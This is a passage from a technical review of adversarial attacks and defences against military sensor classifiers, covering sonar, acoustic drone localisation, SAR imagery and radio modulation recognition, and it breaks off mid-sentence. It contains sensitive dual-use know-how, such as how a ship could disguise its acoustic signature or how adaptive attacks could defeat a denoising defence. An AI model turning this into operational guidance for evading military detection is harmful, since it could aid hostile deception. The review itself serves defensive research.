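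Seawater also absorbs high frequencies more than low ones. Thorp's formula, a standard approximation, gives a loss of about 0.07 dB per kilometre at 1 kHz and 0.8 dB per kilometre at 8 kHz, the highest frequency that Feng and colleagues' classifiers receive. Over 10 kilometres, the perturbation therefore loses about 7 dB more at 8 kHz than at 1 kHz. An attacker who knows the distance can compensate by transmitting the high frequencies more strongly.

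Doppler shifts are proportionally far larger for underwater sound than for radio. A ship approaching at 5 metres per second raises every frequency by a third of one percent, or 3.3 Hz at 1 kHz. This hardly affects a Mel-spectrogram, whose bands are about 30 Hz apart there, but it would affect a classifier that measures narrow spectral lines from engines. The motion also shortens a five-second perturbation by 17 milliseconds, so its end arrives almost two time steps early.

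Ambient noise limits the distance at which a perturbation can work. Omeke and colleagues report that shipping noise dominates between 10 and 1,000 Hz near commercial routes, a range that also contains the spectral lines of engines and propellers. If a perturbation has the same spectrum as the ship's noise but is 20 dB weaker, it fades into the background noise at about a tenth of the distance at which the ship's noise does, assuming that sound spreads equally in all directions. Between those two distances, the sonar can still detect the ship but barely picks up the perturbation.

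Military sonars also combine many hydrophones into an array, which can receive sound from one direction at a time. The beam's width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the array's length. A 75-metre array has a beam about 1.1 degrees wide at 1 kHz, or 200 metres across at a distance of 10 kilometres. A sound source 500 metres to one side of a ship at that distance would fall into a different beam. At 100 Hz the beam is ten times as wide and would pick up both the ship and the source. Feng and colleagues' classifiers receive a single spectrogram, with no information about direction.

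No published attack on a sonar classifier appears to include even a simulated underwater channel, and no tank, lake or sea trial was publicly known as of October 2026. Navies may have run such trials in secret, but outsiders cannot check how much of a perturbation survived in them. Omeke and colleagues list "physics-constrained adversarial examples" among the research gaps, meaning perturbations that stay physically realizable after sound has travelled through water. They argue that this gap weakens defences because adversarial training needs representative attacks.

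Work on speech offers a method for attacking sonar classifiers. Timing errors of less than a millisecond can ruin an attack played through a loudspeaker, according to *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025), so *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) optimises its perturbations over 615 measured room responses. An underwater version could use simulated channels, since programs that trace sound through water of known depth and temperature have existed for decades. This would be an inexpensive next step, and a negative result would also be useful.

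### A ship's own noise or a separate source

*An Overview on Underwater Acoustic Passive Target Recognition Based on Deep Learning* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2023) explains that passive sonar finds a target through the noise the target radiates. A vessel that wants to mislead the classifier can therefore alter its own noise, which has three advantages. Sound from a projector on the hull arrives from the ship's direction with almost the same Doppler shift as the ship's noise, so an array cannot easily separate them. The signal-to-perturbation ratio stays roughly constant with distance, at least until ambient noise dominates. The ship can also measure its own noise continuously.

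A ship can also try to cancel some of its own noise with a sound projector. Cancellation stops working at a phase error of 60 degrees, which corresponds to a distance of 25 cm at 1 kHz and 5 metres at 50 Hz, compared with millimetres for a radar jammer. But a ship radiates sound from its propeller, its engines and much of its hull at once, so a projector that cancels the combined sound in one direction may add to it in another.

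Transmitting an adversarial perturbation underwater takes little acoustic power. A merchant ship with a source level of 175 dB (relative to 1 micropascal at 1 metre) radiates about 2.6 watts of sound, so a perturbation 10 dB weaker takes about a quarter of a watt. Low-frequency projectors are bulky, however, because the wavelength at 50 Hz is 30 metres.

The greater drawback is that the ship becomes easier to hear. Adding that perturbation raises the total radiated power by 0.4 dB, which extends the distance at which a listener could detect the ship by about 5% if sound spreads equally in all directions. But sonar operators search narrow bands, and much of a perturbation's effect comes from adding sound to bands that were quiet. If it raises one of them by 10 dB, a listener in that band can hear the ship about three times as far away. This added risk of detection would usually outweigh the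 benefit of fooling a classifier for a submarine, which is designed to be very quiet, but it might be acceptable for a surface warship that is already loud and is trying to pass as a freighter.

A ship can also change its noise without adding a separate sound, by altering its speed or switching machinery on and off. An attack that searched only these settings would be physically realizable, but it would have far fewer variables to adjust than PGD. Quieter machinery would help against any classifier or human listener, without requiring a model of either.

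A separate source, such as a towed body or a drifting buoy, keeps the extra sound away from the ship. If it is ten times closer to the hydrophone than the ship is, its sound also arrives 20 dB stronger than the same sound played from the ship. But the sound has a different direction, echoes and Doppler shift from the ship's noise. That noise takes more than three seconds to reach a buoy 5 kilometres away, so the buoy can't cancel it and on average can only raise the level in a band. The buoy would need a universal perturbation that only adds sound, whereas Feng and colleagues' perturbations also lower values and are computed separately for every segment.

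Omeke and colleagues mention the cruder possibility of masking a submarine with synthetic whale calls. This is ordinary deception, so a trial of a computed signal should include equally loud whale calls as a control.

### Acoustic sensing in air

Armies use microphones to locate gunfire and detect vehicles and drones. There seem to be no published attacks on classifiers built for these tasks. Feng and colleagues cite earlier software attacks on networks that label everyday sounds. The datasets for such networks can include gunshots and idling engines, but sorting clips of city noise is very different from recognising a distant rifle through wind and echoes.

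The closest experiment concerns localisation, not classification. *On Adversarial Attacks In Acoustic Localization* (Shor, Baskin and Bronstein, 2025) studies a drone that works out its position indoors from the sound of its rotors. The sound reflects off the walls, a ring of microphones on the drone records it, and a neural network estimates two coordinates. The system could help a drone fly without GPS or light, but it does not help anyone else find or identify the drone.

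The attacker places one loudspeaker in the room and plays a repeating sound made of sine waves between 50 Hz and 2 kHz. A white-box attack based on PGD adjusts the strength of each wave to raise the network's error across all drone positions, so the perturbation is universal. A learned model of the room's acoustics computes how the rotor sound and the loudspeaker's sound reach each microphone. This simulated-physics test is more complete than those used for any attack on sonar because it includes the perturbation's path from a specific location to the sensor.

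The average error rose from just under 5% of the room's size to 37.4%. The paper's discussion calls this an increase of up to 37%, but 37.4% is the final error. In a square room, a system that ignored its microphones and always guessed the centre would have an error of 29% if each coordinate is counted separately, or 41% if total distance is used. The strongest attack therefore left the network with little useful information about its position. That attack was also loud, since it was allowed up to half the average amplitude and power of the rotor sound. With an eighth of that power limit and a tenth of that amplitude limit, the error was still about 22%.

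Without any attack, white noise with half the standard deviation of the rotor signal raised the error to only 14.7%, so the computed sound probably does more than mask the rotors. The comparison isn't exact, because the attack is limited at the loudspeaker and the noise at the microphones. An optimised loudspeaker position was hardly more effective than the centre of the room, which helps an attacker who has little choice of position.

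Shor and colleagues also propose a defence that uses the drone's control over its own sound. The drone shifts the timing of all its rotors by a known amount *j*. Its own sound shifts with them, but the loudspeaker's does not. If *s*(*t*; *j*) is the recording at time *t* with that shift and *σ*(*t*) the attacker's contribution, then

$$s(j;\,j)-s(0;\,0)=\sigma(j)-\sigma(0)$$

because the rotor sound is identical in both recordings and drops out. Repeating this for every *j* recovers the attacker's waveform except for one constant, and the drone subtracts it. This brought the error back below 6%.

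The method takes several seconds for each waveform, and the recordings are comparable only if the microphones barely move in that time. It also assumes that the attacker repeats the same sound throughout. Changing the sound at random from one cycle to the next would break the subtraction, though this would weaken the attack somewhat. Shor and colleagues do not test this. They argue that an attacker could not react to the rotor shifts quickly enough, because sound takes time to travel, but random changes would not require the attacker to react.

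## Adversarial training and certified robustness

Adversarial training is the most widely used defence for modulation recognisers, according to *Adapt under Attack and Domain Shift* (Owfi, Bamdad and colleagues, 2025), and SAR researchers use it too. It trains the classifier on perturbed examples with their correct labels. This can make the classifier much more accurate under attack, but mainly against perturbations similar to those used in training. Randomised smoothing provides a mathematical guarantee for every perturbation below a certain energy, but for radio signals that energy is very low.

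### A minimum over a maximum

Ordinary training looks for the weights *θ* that give the lowest average loss on the training data. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has perturbed every example as harmfully as the rules allow:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which FGSM and PGD solve approximately. For each batch of examples, the training program runs PGD against the current weights, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed examples. *SafeAMC* (Maroto, Bovet and Frossard, 2021) points out that these perturbations cannot be reused later because the weights will have changed. With ten PGD steps per example, training needs roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

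The formula covers only perturbations in the set *S*, so the designer has to guess what an attacker will do. Even inside *S*, PGD may miss the worst perturbation, and the network may learn to resist only the perturbations that PGD finds.

### Pixel perturbations in SAR images

In *ARMOR*, Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) set out to build robust SAR classifiers small enough for a satellite's processor. They trained three convolutional networks with ten-step PGD, allowing each pixel to change by up to 8 grey levels out of 255. They then removed the channels that contributed least and rounded most of the weights to 8 bits. They tested the networks with a 20-step white-box PGD attack under the same pixel limit. The table gives the share of all test images that the networks classified correctly.

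| Dataset and network | No attack | PGD | PGD, after compression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSTAR, Attn-CNN | 97.6% | 75.7% | 73.8% |
| MSTAR, AlexNet | 92.3% | 75.4% | 73.1% |
| MSTAR, Two-Stream | 94.8% | 83.8% | 82.5% |
| FUSAR-Ship, Attn-CNN | 54.5% | 42.4% | 40.7% |
| FUSAR-Ship, AlexNet | 45.0% | 39.0% | 39.0% |
| FUSAR-Ship, Two-Stream | 52.1% | 41.8% | 41.3% |

For comparison, in the 2022 paper by Peng and colleagues, PGD with a limit of only 1.3 grey levels fooled an AlexNet without adversarial training on 66% of MSTAR images. That network scored 96.3% without an attack, so adversarial training may have lowered AlexNet's accuracy on unattacked images by about four percentage points. Both comparisons are inexact because the networks in the two papers were trained differently.

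The results on FUSAR-Ship, which has five classes of ship in this experiment, are harder to interpret. The attack lowers AlexNet's accuracy by only six points, but that accuracy was already low. A small drop is a good sign only when the accuracy without an attack is high, because a classifier that gave every image the same label would have no drop.

Goodwin, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*, simulated SAR images of 715 cylinders, cones and similar objects. They applied FGSM to the complex radar signal and formed the adversarial training images from the perturbed signal, so the network never trained on a pattern that image formation could not produce. With this training, accuracy without an attack fell from 89.6% to 87.1%.

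Goodwin and colleagues measured robustness with DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. Training on signal-level perturbations raised the average perturbation DeepFool needed from 2.01% to 2.13% of the image's norm. Adding a second loss term, which keeps the internal features of similar targets close together, raised it to 2.24%. These gains are about the same size as the variation between training runs, so they could be due to chance. DeepFool also changed the finished image, so the test did not measure resistance to the signal-level perturbations used in training.

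### Training on scatterers

In the most informative comparison for SAR, Peng and colleagues trained three versions of the small network AConvNet: one on ordinary MSTAR images, one on images with simulated scatterers from their attack SMGAA, and one on images with PGD perturbations of up to 4 grey levels. The table gives the accuracy of each.

| Test | Ordinary training | Scatterer training | PGD training |
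| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.5% |
| One scatterer | 39.6% | 80.8% | 39.3% |
| Two scatterers | 17.6% | 62.5% | 19.3% |
| Three scatterers | 8.1% | 46.3% | 10.9% |
| PGD | 41.9% | 13.4% | 86.5% |

Scatterer training raised accuracy by an average of 41 points across the three scatterer attacks, while PGD training raised it by only about one. Scatterer training also took little compute, because the attack used in training started from a single random set of scatterers and ran for 20 rounds, whereas the full attack starts from 100 sets and runs for up to 90. Even so, three scatterers still fooled the best-defended network on more than half of the images.

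PGD training fails here because it teaches the network to ignore faint changes across the whole image, while scatterers add a few bright spots. Three scatterers put nearly all their energy into about 96 of AConvNet's 7,744 pixels. Based on the average energy that Peng and colleagues report, each of those pixels changes by about 93 grey levels, which is 23 times the limit used in the PGD training. The scatterers' total energy is also nearly seven times the maximum possible for a PGD perturbation within that limit.

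Scatterer training also cut accuracy under PGD from 41.9% to 13.4%. The network may have learned to rely less on bright points and more on faint detail, which PGD can easily change. The obvious next experiment would be to train on both kinds of perturbation. The network might still be vulnerable to other attacks, because PGD training also gave only partial protection against the image warps that Zhang and colleagues tested.

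The training used simulated scatterers, many of which may have been in the radar shadow, where a real reflector on the ground would return no echo. A defence can include some impossible attacks as long as it also covers the possible ones. Testing the trained network against SAIPAS's simulated corner reflectors, which stay in the same arrangement as the viewing direction changes, would better show its value.

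### The price in modulation recognition

Maroto and colleagues describe their 2021 study as the first to propose a defence against adversarial examples in modulation recognition. They used the 2018 release of RadioML, which has 24 modulations, and trained two networks on seven-step PGD perturbations at a signal-to-perturbation ratio (SPR) of either 20 or 15 dB. They attacked each network with 20-step white-box PGD.

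| Network and training | No attack | SPR 25 dB | SPR 20 dB | SPR 15 dB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VT-CNN2, ordinary | 45.2% | 9.9% | 5.1% | 2.0% |
| VT-CNN2, PGD at 20 dB | 37.2% | 29.2% | 25.1% | 13.7% |
| VT-CNN2, PGD at 15 dB | 32.4% | 30.4% | 27.8% | 21.4% |
| ResNet, ordinary | 60.8% | 24.6% | 17.7% | 10.6% |
| ResNet, PGD at 20 dB | 36.1% | 34.2% | 32.5% | 28.6% |
| ResNet, PGD at 15 dB | 31.2% | 30.5% | 30.0% | 28.1% |

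Even the ordinary networks have low accuracy because the dataset includes signals buried far below the noise. Guessing would give about 4%.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unperturbed signals much more here than for SAR. Training at 20 dB lowers the ResNet's accuracy by 24.7 points on unperturbed signals and raises it by 14.8 points against an attack at 20 dB. If all errors matter equally, the adversarially trained network is better only if the attacker perturbs more than about 63% of the signals. The break-even share is 29% for VT-CNN2, which loses less accuracy and gains more. Stronger training perturbations did not necessarily help, since the ResNet trained at 15 dB did worse in every column than the one trained at 20 dB.

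Noise between the attacker and the receiver makes adversarial training less worthwhile. When Maroto and colleagues added noise 20 dB below the signal after the perturbation, the ordinary ResNet's accuracy under the 20 dB attack rose from 17.7% to 25.1%, while the adversarially trained ResNet's accuracy barely changed. This reduced the gain from training to 7.7 points, which raises the share of signals that must be attacked for training to break even to 76%.

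In a smaller experiment on the 2016 RadioML release, the adversarially trained VT-CNN2 lost accuracy partly because it could no longer tell QAM16 from QAM64, even without an attack. Maroto and colleagues suspect that the training perturbation was strong enough to turn one modulation into the other, in which case training would penalize the network for a correct answer. Moving every QAM64 symbol onto the nearest QAM16 point takes a perturbation about 13 dB below the signal. A perturbation 20 dB below the signal covers less than half that distance, so it can make the two indistinguishable only in combination with noise. Maroto and colleagues suggest setting a different perturbation limit for each modulation.

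Adversarial training also seems to have made the network rely more on the symbols themselves, although Maroto and colleagues illustrate this with only two signals. They computed perturbations intended to make a QPSK signal look like BPSK. For the adversarially trained network, the perturbation pushed the symbols towards the two points that BPSK allows, as would be necessary to mislead a statistically optimal classifier. A smaller shift was enough to fool the ordinary network.

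### Training for unfamiliar attacks

A network trained against one attack often remains vulnerable to others. Owfi and colleagues address this with meta-learning, which trains a network to adapt quickly to new tasks. Each task is a pairing of an attack algorithm with a surrogate model. For task *i*, the program first takes a trial step on some of the perturbed signals, then measures the loss of the adapted weights on the others and uses that loss to update the original weights:

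$$\theta_i'=\theta-\alpha\nabla_\theta L_i^{\text{support}}(\theta),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\nabla_\theta\sum_i L_i^{\text{query}}(\theta_i')$$

Here *α* and *β* are step sizes. The second update favours weights that one small step can adapt to a new attack.

The experiment paired five attack algorithms, including FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack, with eleven surrogate architectures. Owfi and colleagues trained the network on 50 of the 55 pairings, using the 2016 RadioML release. They tested it with the other five pairings on the 2018 release, restricted to the seven modulations that both releases contain, where guessing would be right 14% of the time. Without any adaptation, the network classified 46% of the attacked signals correctly, compared with 34% after standard adversarial training and 20% after ordinary training.

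The network could also adapt to the new data using ten labelled signals per modulation and many unlabelled ones. During this stage, a second network was trained to tell the two datasets apart using the classifier's internal features, while the classifier learned features that made this difficult. Accuracy under attack then rose to 61% with meta-learning and 48% with standard adversarial training.

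The attacks were less unfamiliar than the paper suggests. Each algorithm appears in eleven pairings and only five pairings were held out, so every algorithm must also have appeared in training. The labelled signals used for adaptation also contained the attacker's perturbations. An attacker who waited until adaptation ended, or changed method afterwards, would leave the network tuned to the wrong interference. An intelligence receiver may have no labelled signals for adaptation, because an opponent does not disclose the modulation.

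Owfi and colleagues do not report accuracy on unattacked signals. The cost of meta-learning, which matters so much in Maroto's results, therefore remains unknown.

### Attacks designed for the defence

A defence can appear strong because nobody has attacked it competently, as defensive distillation did before Carlini and Wagner broke it. An adaptive attack is designed to get around a defence using knowledge of how it works. If a defence adds random noise, for example, the attacker averages the gradient over many noisy copies. If it rounds numbers, which leaves no useful gradient, the attacker computes the perturbation on a version without rounding.

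Adversarial training builds the defence into the network's weights, so a white-box attacker who recomputes PGD on those weights already accounts for much of it. A thorough attacker would also try perturbations that the training didn't cover. The table shows how each study's attacks compare with this standard.

| Defence | Attack in the test | Did the attack take account of the defence? |
| --- | --- | --- |
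| Wickramasinghe and colleagues: PGD training | PGD with the training limit | Yes for the weights, but not for gaps in the training |
| Peng and colleagues: scatterer training | Scatterers and PGD | Probably, and PGD exposed a gap |
| Maroto and colleagues: PGD training | PGD at three strengths | Yes for the weights, but not for gaps in the training |
| Goodwin and colleagues: FGSM on the radar signal | DeepFool on the finished image | Yes for the weights, but not for the stage that the training protects |
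| Owfi and colleagues: meta-learning | Perturbations from surrogates | No |
| Kim and colleagues: randomised smoothing | Perturbations of the received signal | No attack averaged over the noisy copies |

Peng and colleagues very likely recomputed the scatterers for each defended network. Three scatterers computed on one network fool a different network on only about 26% of images, on average, but three scatterers fooled the PGD-trained AConvNet on 89%. Accuracy under PGD also fell after scatterer training, which makes sense only if the attacker used the retrained network's weights.

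There is no sign that rounding hid a weakness in the compressed SAR networks by blocking the gradients PGD uses. Blocked gradients would tend to raise accuracy under PGD, but the compressed networks' accuracy is close to that of the uncompressed versions and usually slightly lower. A more demanding test would start PGD from many random points, add a different attack algorithm and raise the perturbation limit until accuracy falls to zero. If accuracy stayed high with an unlimited perturbation, the attack would not be working properly.

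### The randomised-smoothing guarantee

Randomised smoothing replaces the search for attacks with a proof. The receiver makes many copies of a signal, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, classifies them all and outputs the most common label. Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise in every number and *p* the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. In its two-class form, the guarantee that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019 states that no perturbation with an L2 norm below

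$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the output. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. With more than two classes, the formula remains safe if all the losing labels count as one class.

A flat decision boundary shows where the formula comes from. In any given direction, the added noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. If 99% of the noisy copies fall on the correct side, the boundary must be 2.33*σ* from the original input. A perturbation aimed straight at the boundary shifts all the copies towards it, and the vote is tied once the shift reaches 2.33*σ*. The proof shows that no curved boundary with the same *p* allows a smaller perturbation to tie the vote. The guarantee holds however the attacker computes the perturbation, so it also covers adaptive attacks.

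Take a radio signal of 128 complex samples with unit power. Its total energy is 128, so its norm is 11.3. With *σ* = 0.1 in each of I and Q, the added noise has a power of 2 × 0.1² = 0.02, which is 17 dB below the signal. If *p* is 0.99, then

$$R=0.1\times 2.33=0.233,\qquad \text{SPR}=10\log_{10}\frac{128}{0.233^2}\approx 34\ \text{dB}$$

The guarantee therefore covers only perturbations with less than 1/2,000 of the signal's power. Most of the radio attacks described so far were much stronger, with an SPR of 10 to 20 dB.

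Certifying against every perturbation 10 dB below the signal requires *R* = √12.8 ≈ 3.58, and therefore *σ* = 3.58/2.33 ≈ 1.54. The added noise then has a power of 4.7, nearly 7 dB above the signal, and the classifier must still give the same label to 99% of the noisy copies. A modulation recogniser with only 128 input samples is very unlikely to do this.

Choosing a different *σ* does not help, because the ratio between the two powers depends only on *p* and the number of samples *n*:

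$$\frac{\text{energy of the certified perturbation}}{\text{energy of the added noise}}=\frac{\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)\big)^2}{2n}$$

For *p* = 0.99 and 128 samples, the ratio is 2%, or −17 dB. With 1,024 samples it is −26 dB, although a classifier can also tolerate more noise when it has more samples. A higher *p* improves the ratio slowly and takes many more votes to establish. It takes about 300 unanimous votes to show with 95% confidence that *p* is at least 0.99, and about 30,000 to show that it is at least 0.9999. A receiver would have to run the network once per vote for every short stretch of signal.

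### Smoothing a modulation recogniser

Kim and colleagues applied smoothing to VT-CNN2 in two stages. They first added noisy copies of each signal to the training data. With ten copies and a *σ* of 0.001 or 0.005, the network became more accurate at every perturbation strength they tried. They explain that extra data help in any case, because the training set has fewer signals than the network has weights. With a *σ* of 0.01, the network resisted strong perturbations better but weak ones less well. More copies improved robustness but lengthened training.

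In the second stage, the receiver classifies 20 noisy copies of each incoming signal and gives no answer if the winning label's lead over the runner-up could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues describe two perturbed QAM64 signals. For the first, 14 copies were classified as QAM64 and 6 as QAM16, so the receiver gave no answer. For the second, all 20 were classified as QAM64, and they call this answer certified with 95% confidence.

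The paper reports no radius, so that certificate covers the vote and not a perturbation of any stated size. The radius *R* can still be calculated. Twenty unanimous votes establish with 95% confidence only that *p* is at least 0.86, which gives an *R* of 1.08*σ*. The added noise affects 256 numbers, so its norm is 16*σ*. Even the best possible vote therefore guarantees protection only against perturbations about 23 dB weaker than the added noise, which was itself chosen to be barely noticeable. The accuracy gains in the first stage may be useful in practice, but the guarantee does not explain them.

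### Reflectors and waveforms under an energy bound

The guarantee covers an added change of any shape if its energy is below the limit. This includes a reflector's echo that is weak enough at the classifier's input, but SMGAA's three scatterers have an average norm of 3.58 in an image whose pixels range from 0 to 1. That happens to equal *R* in the radio example, so certifying it at *p* = 0.99 again requires a *σ* of 1.54, which is enough noise to hide the vehicle.

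If the software rescales the image to its brightest pixel, a reflector 1.5 dB brighter than the vehicle also darkens the rest of the image by 16%. This darkening counts towards the energy of the perturbation, even though the reflector added nothing to those pixels.

Changes to a waveform fit the bound even less well. If a receiver's phase reference is off by an angle *θ*, every sample rotates by *θ*, and the norm of the difference is 2 sin(*θ*/2) times the norm of the signal. With *σ* = 0.1 and *p* = 0.99, the guarantee covers a rotation of only 1.2 degrees, although rotation leaves the modulation unchanged. Replacing the signal with an unrelated one of equal power produces a difference 3 dB stronger than the signal, which is far outside the bound, so the guarantee does not cover an operator who switches to another waveform.

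If the smoothed classifier mislabels the unperturbed signal, the guarantee means only that it will give the same wrong label for any perturbation within radius *R*. To certify a classifier against rotations, delays or changes in reflector position, a designer would have to randomise those quantities instead of the individual signal samples, and prove a separate bound for each.

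## Cleaning signals, detecting attacks and combining sensors

Adversarial training and smoothing change how the classifier is trained or run. An operator can also leave the classifier unchanged and clean its input, flag suspicious inputs, or compare its answers with another sensor's. These defences are easy to add to a system already in service, but it is also easy to overestimate how well they work. Perturbations computed for the classifier alone may fail against the protected system even if an attacker who knew about the defence would succeed.

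### Denoising a radio signal

In *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) adapt an image generator called JiT to modulation recognition. They assume that real signals occupy a small part of the space of all possible sample sequences, and that a perturbation pushes a signal out of that part. A denoising network learns to move the signal back.

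For training, they take a clean signal *x*, mix it with Gaussian noise *ε* and give the network the mixture along with the mixing time *t*:

$$x_t = t\,x + (1-t)\,\varepsilon$$

At *t* = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at *t* = 1 it is the clean signal. The network predicts the clean signal *x̂*, and the loss compares the direction from the mixture to *x̂* with the direction to *x*:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left\|\frac{\hat x-x_t}{1-t}-\frac{x-x_t}{1-t}\right\|^2=\mathbb{E}\,\frac{\|\hat x-x\|^2}{(1-t)^2}$$

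This is the ordinary squared error, with extra weight on signals that contain little noise. Training uses no adversarial examples.

In operation, the receiver passes each incoming signal through the network once and sends the output to the unchanged classifier. The receiver adds no noise, but it has to give the network a start time, which represents the expected noise level. A lower start time makes the network alter the signal more.

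The tests used the 24 modulations in the 2018 RadioML dataset at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 dB. The table shows the classifier's accuracy after denoising. PGD and AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks, could change each value in the input signal by up to the limit shown.

| Start time | No attack | PGD, 0.1 | AutoAttack, 0.1 | PGD, 0.2 | DeepFool, 5 steps | Carlini-Wagner, 9 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
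| 0.70 | 37.7% | 39.0% | 32.3% | 36.7% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| 0.80 | 53.5% | 45.0% | 41.0% | 38.6% | 50.5% | 46.7% |
| 0.85 | 70.0% | 42.3% | 46.7% | 37.1% | 60.1% | 61.3% |
| 0.90 | 80.4% | 37.9% | 49.3% | 34.1% | 71.5% | 70.7% |

Liu and colleagues chose 0.85 as a fixed setting because the type of attack is not known in advance. This setting lowers accuracy on clean signals by 10 points compared with 0.90, and probably by more compared with no denoising. Part of the loss may come from a mismatch in scale. In training, a mixture with *t* = 0.85 contains the signal at 85% of its amplitude, but an incoming signal arrives at full amplitude.

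On clean signals, the denoiser's accuracy is 10.2% higher in relative terms than that of a classifier adversarially trained on PGD examples, which scores about 63.5%. Under PGD, the relative gain is at least 20.6%, or roughly six to seven percentage points. The gap is much larger for attacks that differ from PGD. After five steps of DeepFool, the adversarially trained classifier is right on 30.2% of signals and the denoised one on 60.1%. Training the denoiser took 1.21 GPU hours, compared with 14.68 for adversarial training. The most damaging attack was a version of PGD with momentum, which cut accuracy to 22.8% at the highest limit.

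Liu and colleagues report no attack computed through the denoiser, and their results suggest that the perturbations targeted the classifier alone. AutoAttack includes an improved form of PGD, so it should normally do at least as much damage as PGD to the system it targets. At the same perturbation limit, however, it does less damage than PGD to the denoised classifier. DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack make such small changes that almost any later processing can undo them, as a blur did for the Carlini-Wagner attack in Peng and colleagues' SAR tests.

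An adaptive attack would be straightforward. With denoiser *D* and classifier *C*, the attacker needs the gradient of *L*(*C*(*D*(*x* + *δ*)), *y*) with respect to *δ*. The denoiser is a single differentiable pass without randomness, so ordinary backpropagation can compute this gradient for PGD. If the attacks on the adversarially trained classifier used that classifier's own gradients, as is usual, it faced a harder test than the denoiser did. Research on photographs sets a higher standard. For example, *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) tests its purifier with up to 200 steps of PGD and averages the gradient over the purifier's random choices.

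### Filters and autoencoders

Earlier methods clean the signal more crudely. *Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (2024) weakens the high frequencies, which hold a larger share of the energy in perturbations than in RadioML signals. Training a classifier on filtered signals raised its accuracy under FGSM and PGD by 20% on average. An attacker who knows about the filter can keep the perturbation within the frequencies that pass, as Guesmi and Alouani did with their radar perturbation.

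An autoencoder compresses a signal and reconstructs it. *Mitigation of Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Classifiers Utilizing AutoEncoder Pre-training* (2019) uses one to pre-train the classifier but does not feed it reconstructed signals. Newer methods reconstruct the signal or remove the samples that most harm the classification. Liu and colleagues describe several of these methods but compare their own denoiser only with adversarial training, so it is unclear whether the denoiser improves on the other methods.

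There is less evidence for SAR. Arun, Soni and Raj (2026), in *Towards Adversarial Robustness of SAR ATR via GANs and Deep Learning*, review generative models that clean SAR images and note that no large benchmark exists for the diffusion-based ones.

### Statistical tests for an attack

A detector does not have to recover the right label, only to warn that the label is unreliable. Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller proposed two such tests for radio signals in 2019. The first uses the peak-to-average power ratio:

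$$\text{PAPR}=\frac{\max_k |x_k|^2}{\frac1n\sum_k |x_k|^2}$$

Distance weakens the peak and the average by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. But the ratio depends on the modulation, so signals the classifier labels QPSK should have ratios typical of QPSK. The second test uses the entropy of the classifier's probabilities, which is close to zero when one class receives nearly all the probability and higher when several classes share it.

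Both tests compare a batch of signals with a reference batch. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions *F*₁ and *F*₂:

$$D=\max_u |F_1(u)-F_2(u)|$$

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if both batches come from the same distribution. With 50 signals per batch, the power-ratio test gave p-values of 0.0004 or less for FGSM attacks on BPSK, QPSK and 8PSK, but 0.24 for QAM16. With 200 signals, the QAM16 p-value fell to 0.014. The entropy test gave p-values below 0.00001 for all four modulations, even with 50 signals.

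Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller do not give a false-alarm rate, but they did compare clean batches with other clean batches. Two of the eight comparisons with 50 signals gave p-values below 0.05, which would be false alarms at that threshold. They expected values close to 1, but p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 when both batches come from the same distribution. Measuring the false-alarm rate would require many repeated comparisons.

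The tests also need batches in which many signals are perturbed, so an attacker could weaken the evidence by perturbing only a few. The researchers tried no attack designed to preserve the power ratio or the entropy. Echoes can also change the power ratio. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Wireless Communications using RF Data* (2020) cautions that the test on the classifier's outputs depends on the waveform and the channel.

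### Rejecting single signals and images

In *Countermeasures Against Adversarial Examples in Radio Signal Classification*, a letter first published in 2021, Zhang, Lambotharan and colleagues (2024) judge each signal separately. They pass the features from the last layer of VT-CNN2 to a set of support vector machines, which score how well the features fit each modulation. The receiver accepts the highest-scoring label only if its score exceeds a threshold. The method relies on their finding that an adversarial perturbation grows much more than noise of the same power as it passes through the network's layers.

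The threshold was set to reject 10% of the clean signals that the system would otherwise have classified correctly. The attack was adaptive, because it followed the gradient through both the network and the support vector machines and had to produce a wrong label that passed the threshold. However, it took only one step, and PGD would probably have done better.

At a signal-to-perturbation ratio (SPR) of 20 dB, the protected system classified correctly or rejected 74% of the attacked signals, averaged over the nine reported modulations, while the unprotected network classified 43% correctly. At 10 dB, the figures were 32% and 7%. The protected system did very poorly on the most common phase modulations, with rates of 7% for BPSK, 6% for 8PSK and 2% for QPSK.

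*Conformal Shield* (Wen, Ke and colleagues, 2024) has the classifier output a set of plausible labels instead of one. It uses clean signals to set the threshold for excluding improbable labels, aiming for the set to contain the true label at least 90% of the time. An attack often makes several labels plausible, so an unusually large set is a warning. Sets grew clearly as PGD and Carlini and Wagner perturbations became stronger, but not under weak FGSM attacks. A second score, which pools evidence from a longer stretch of signal, shifted even at an SPR of 20 dB.

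Wen and colleagues do not report a detection rate or a false-alarm rate. Their attacker knows the classifier but does not try to evade the detector. An attacker who made the classifier very confident in one wrong label could keep the set small.

For SAR, Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*, use a Bayesian neural network, which learns a range of plausible values for each weight. They classify an image *T* times with different weights drawn from these ranges. If **p**ᵢ are the class probabilities from run *i* and *H* is entropy, the warning score is

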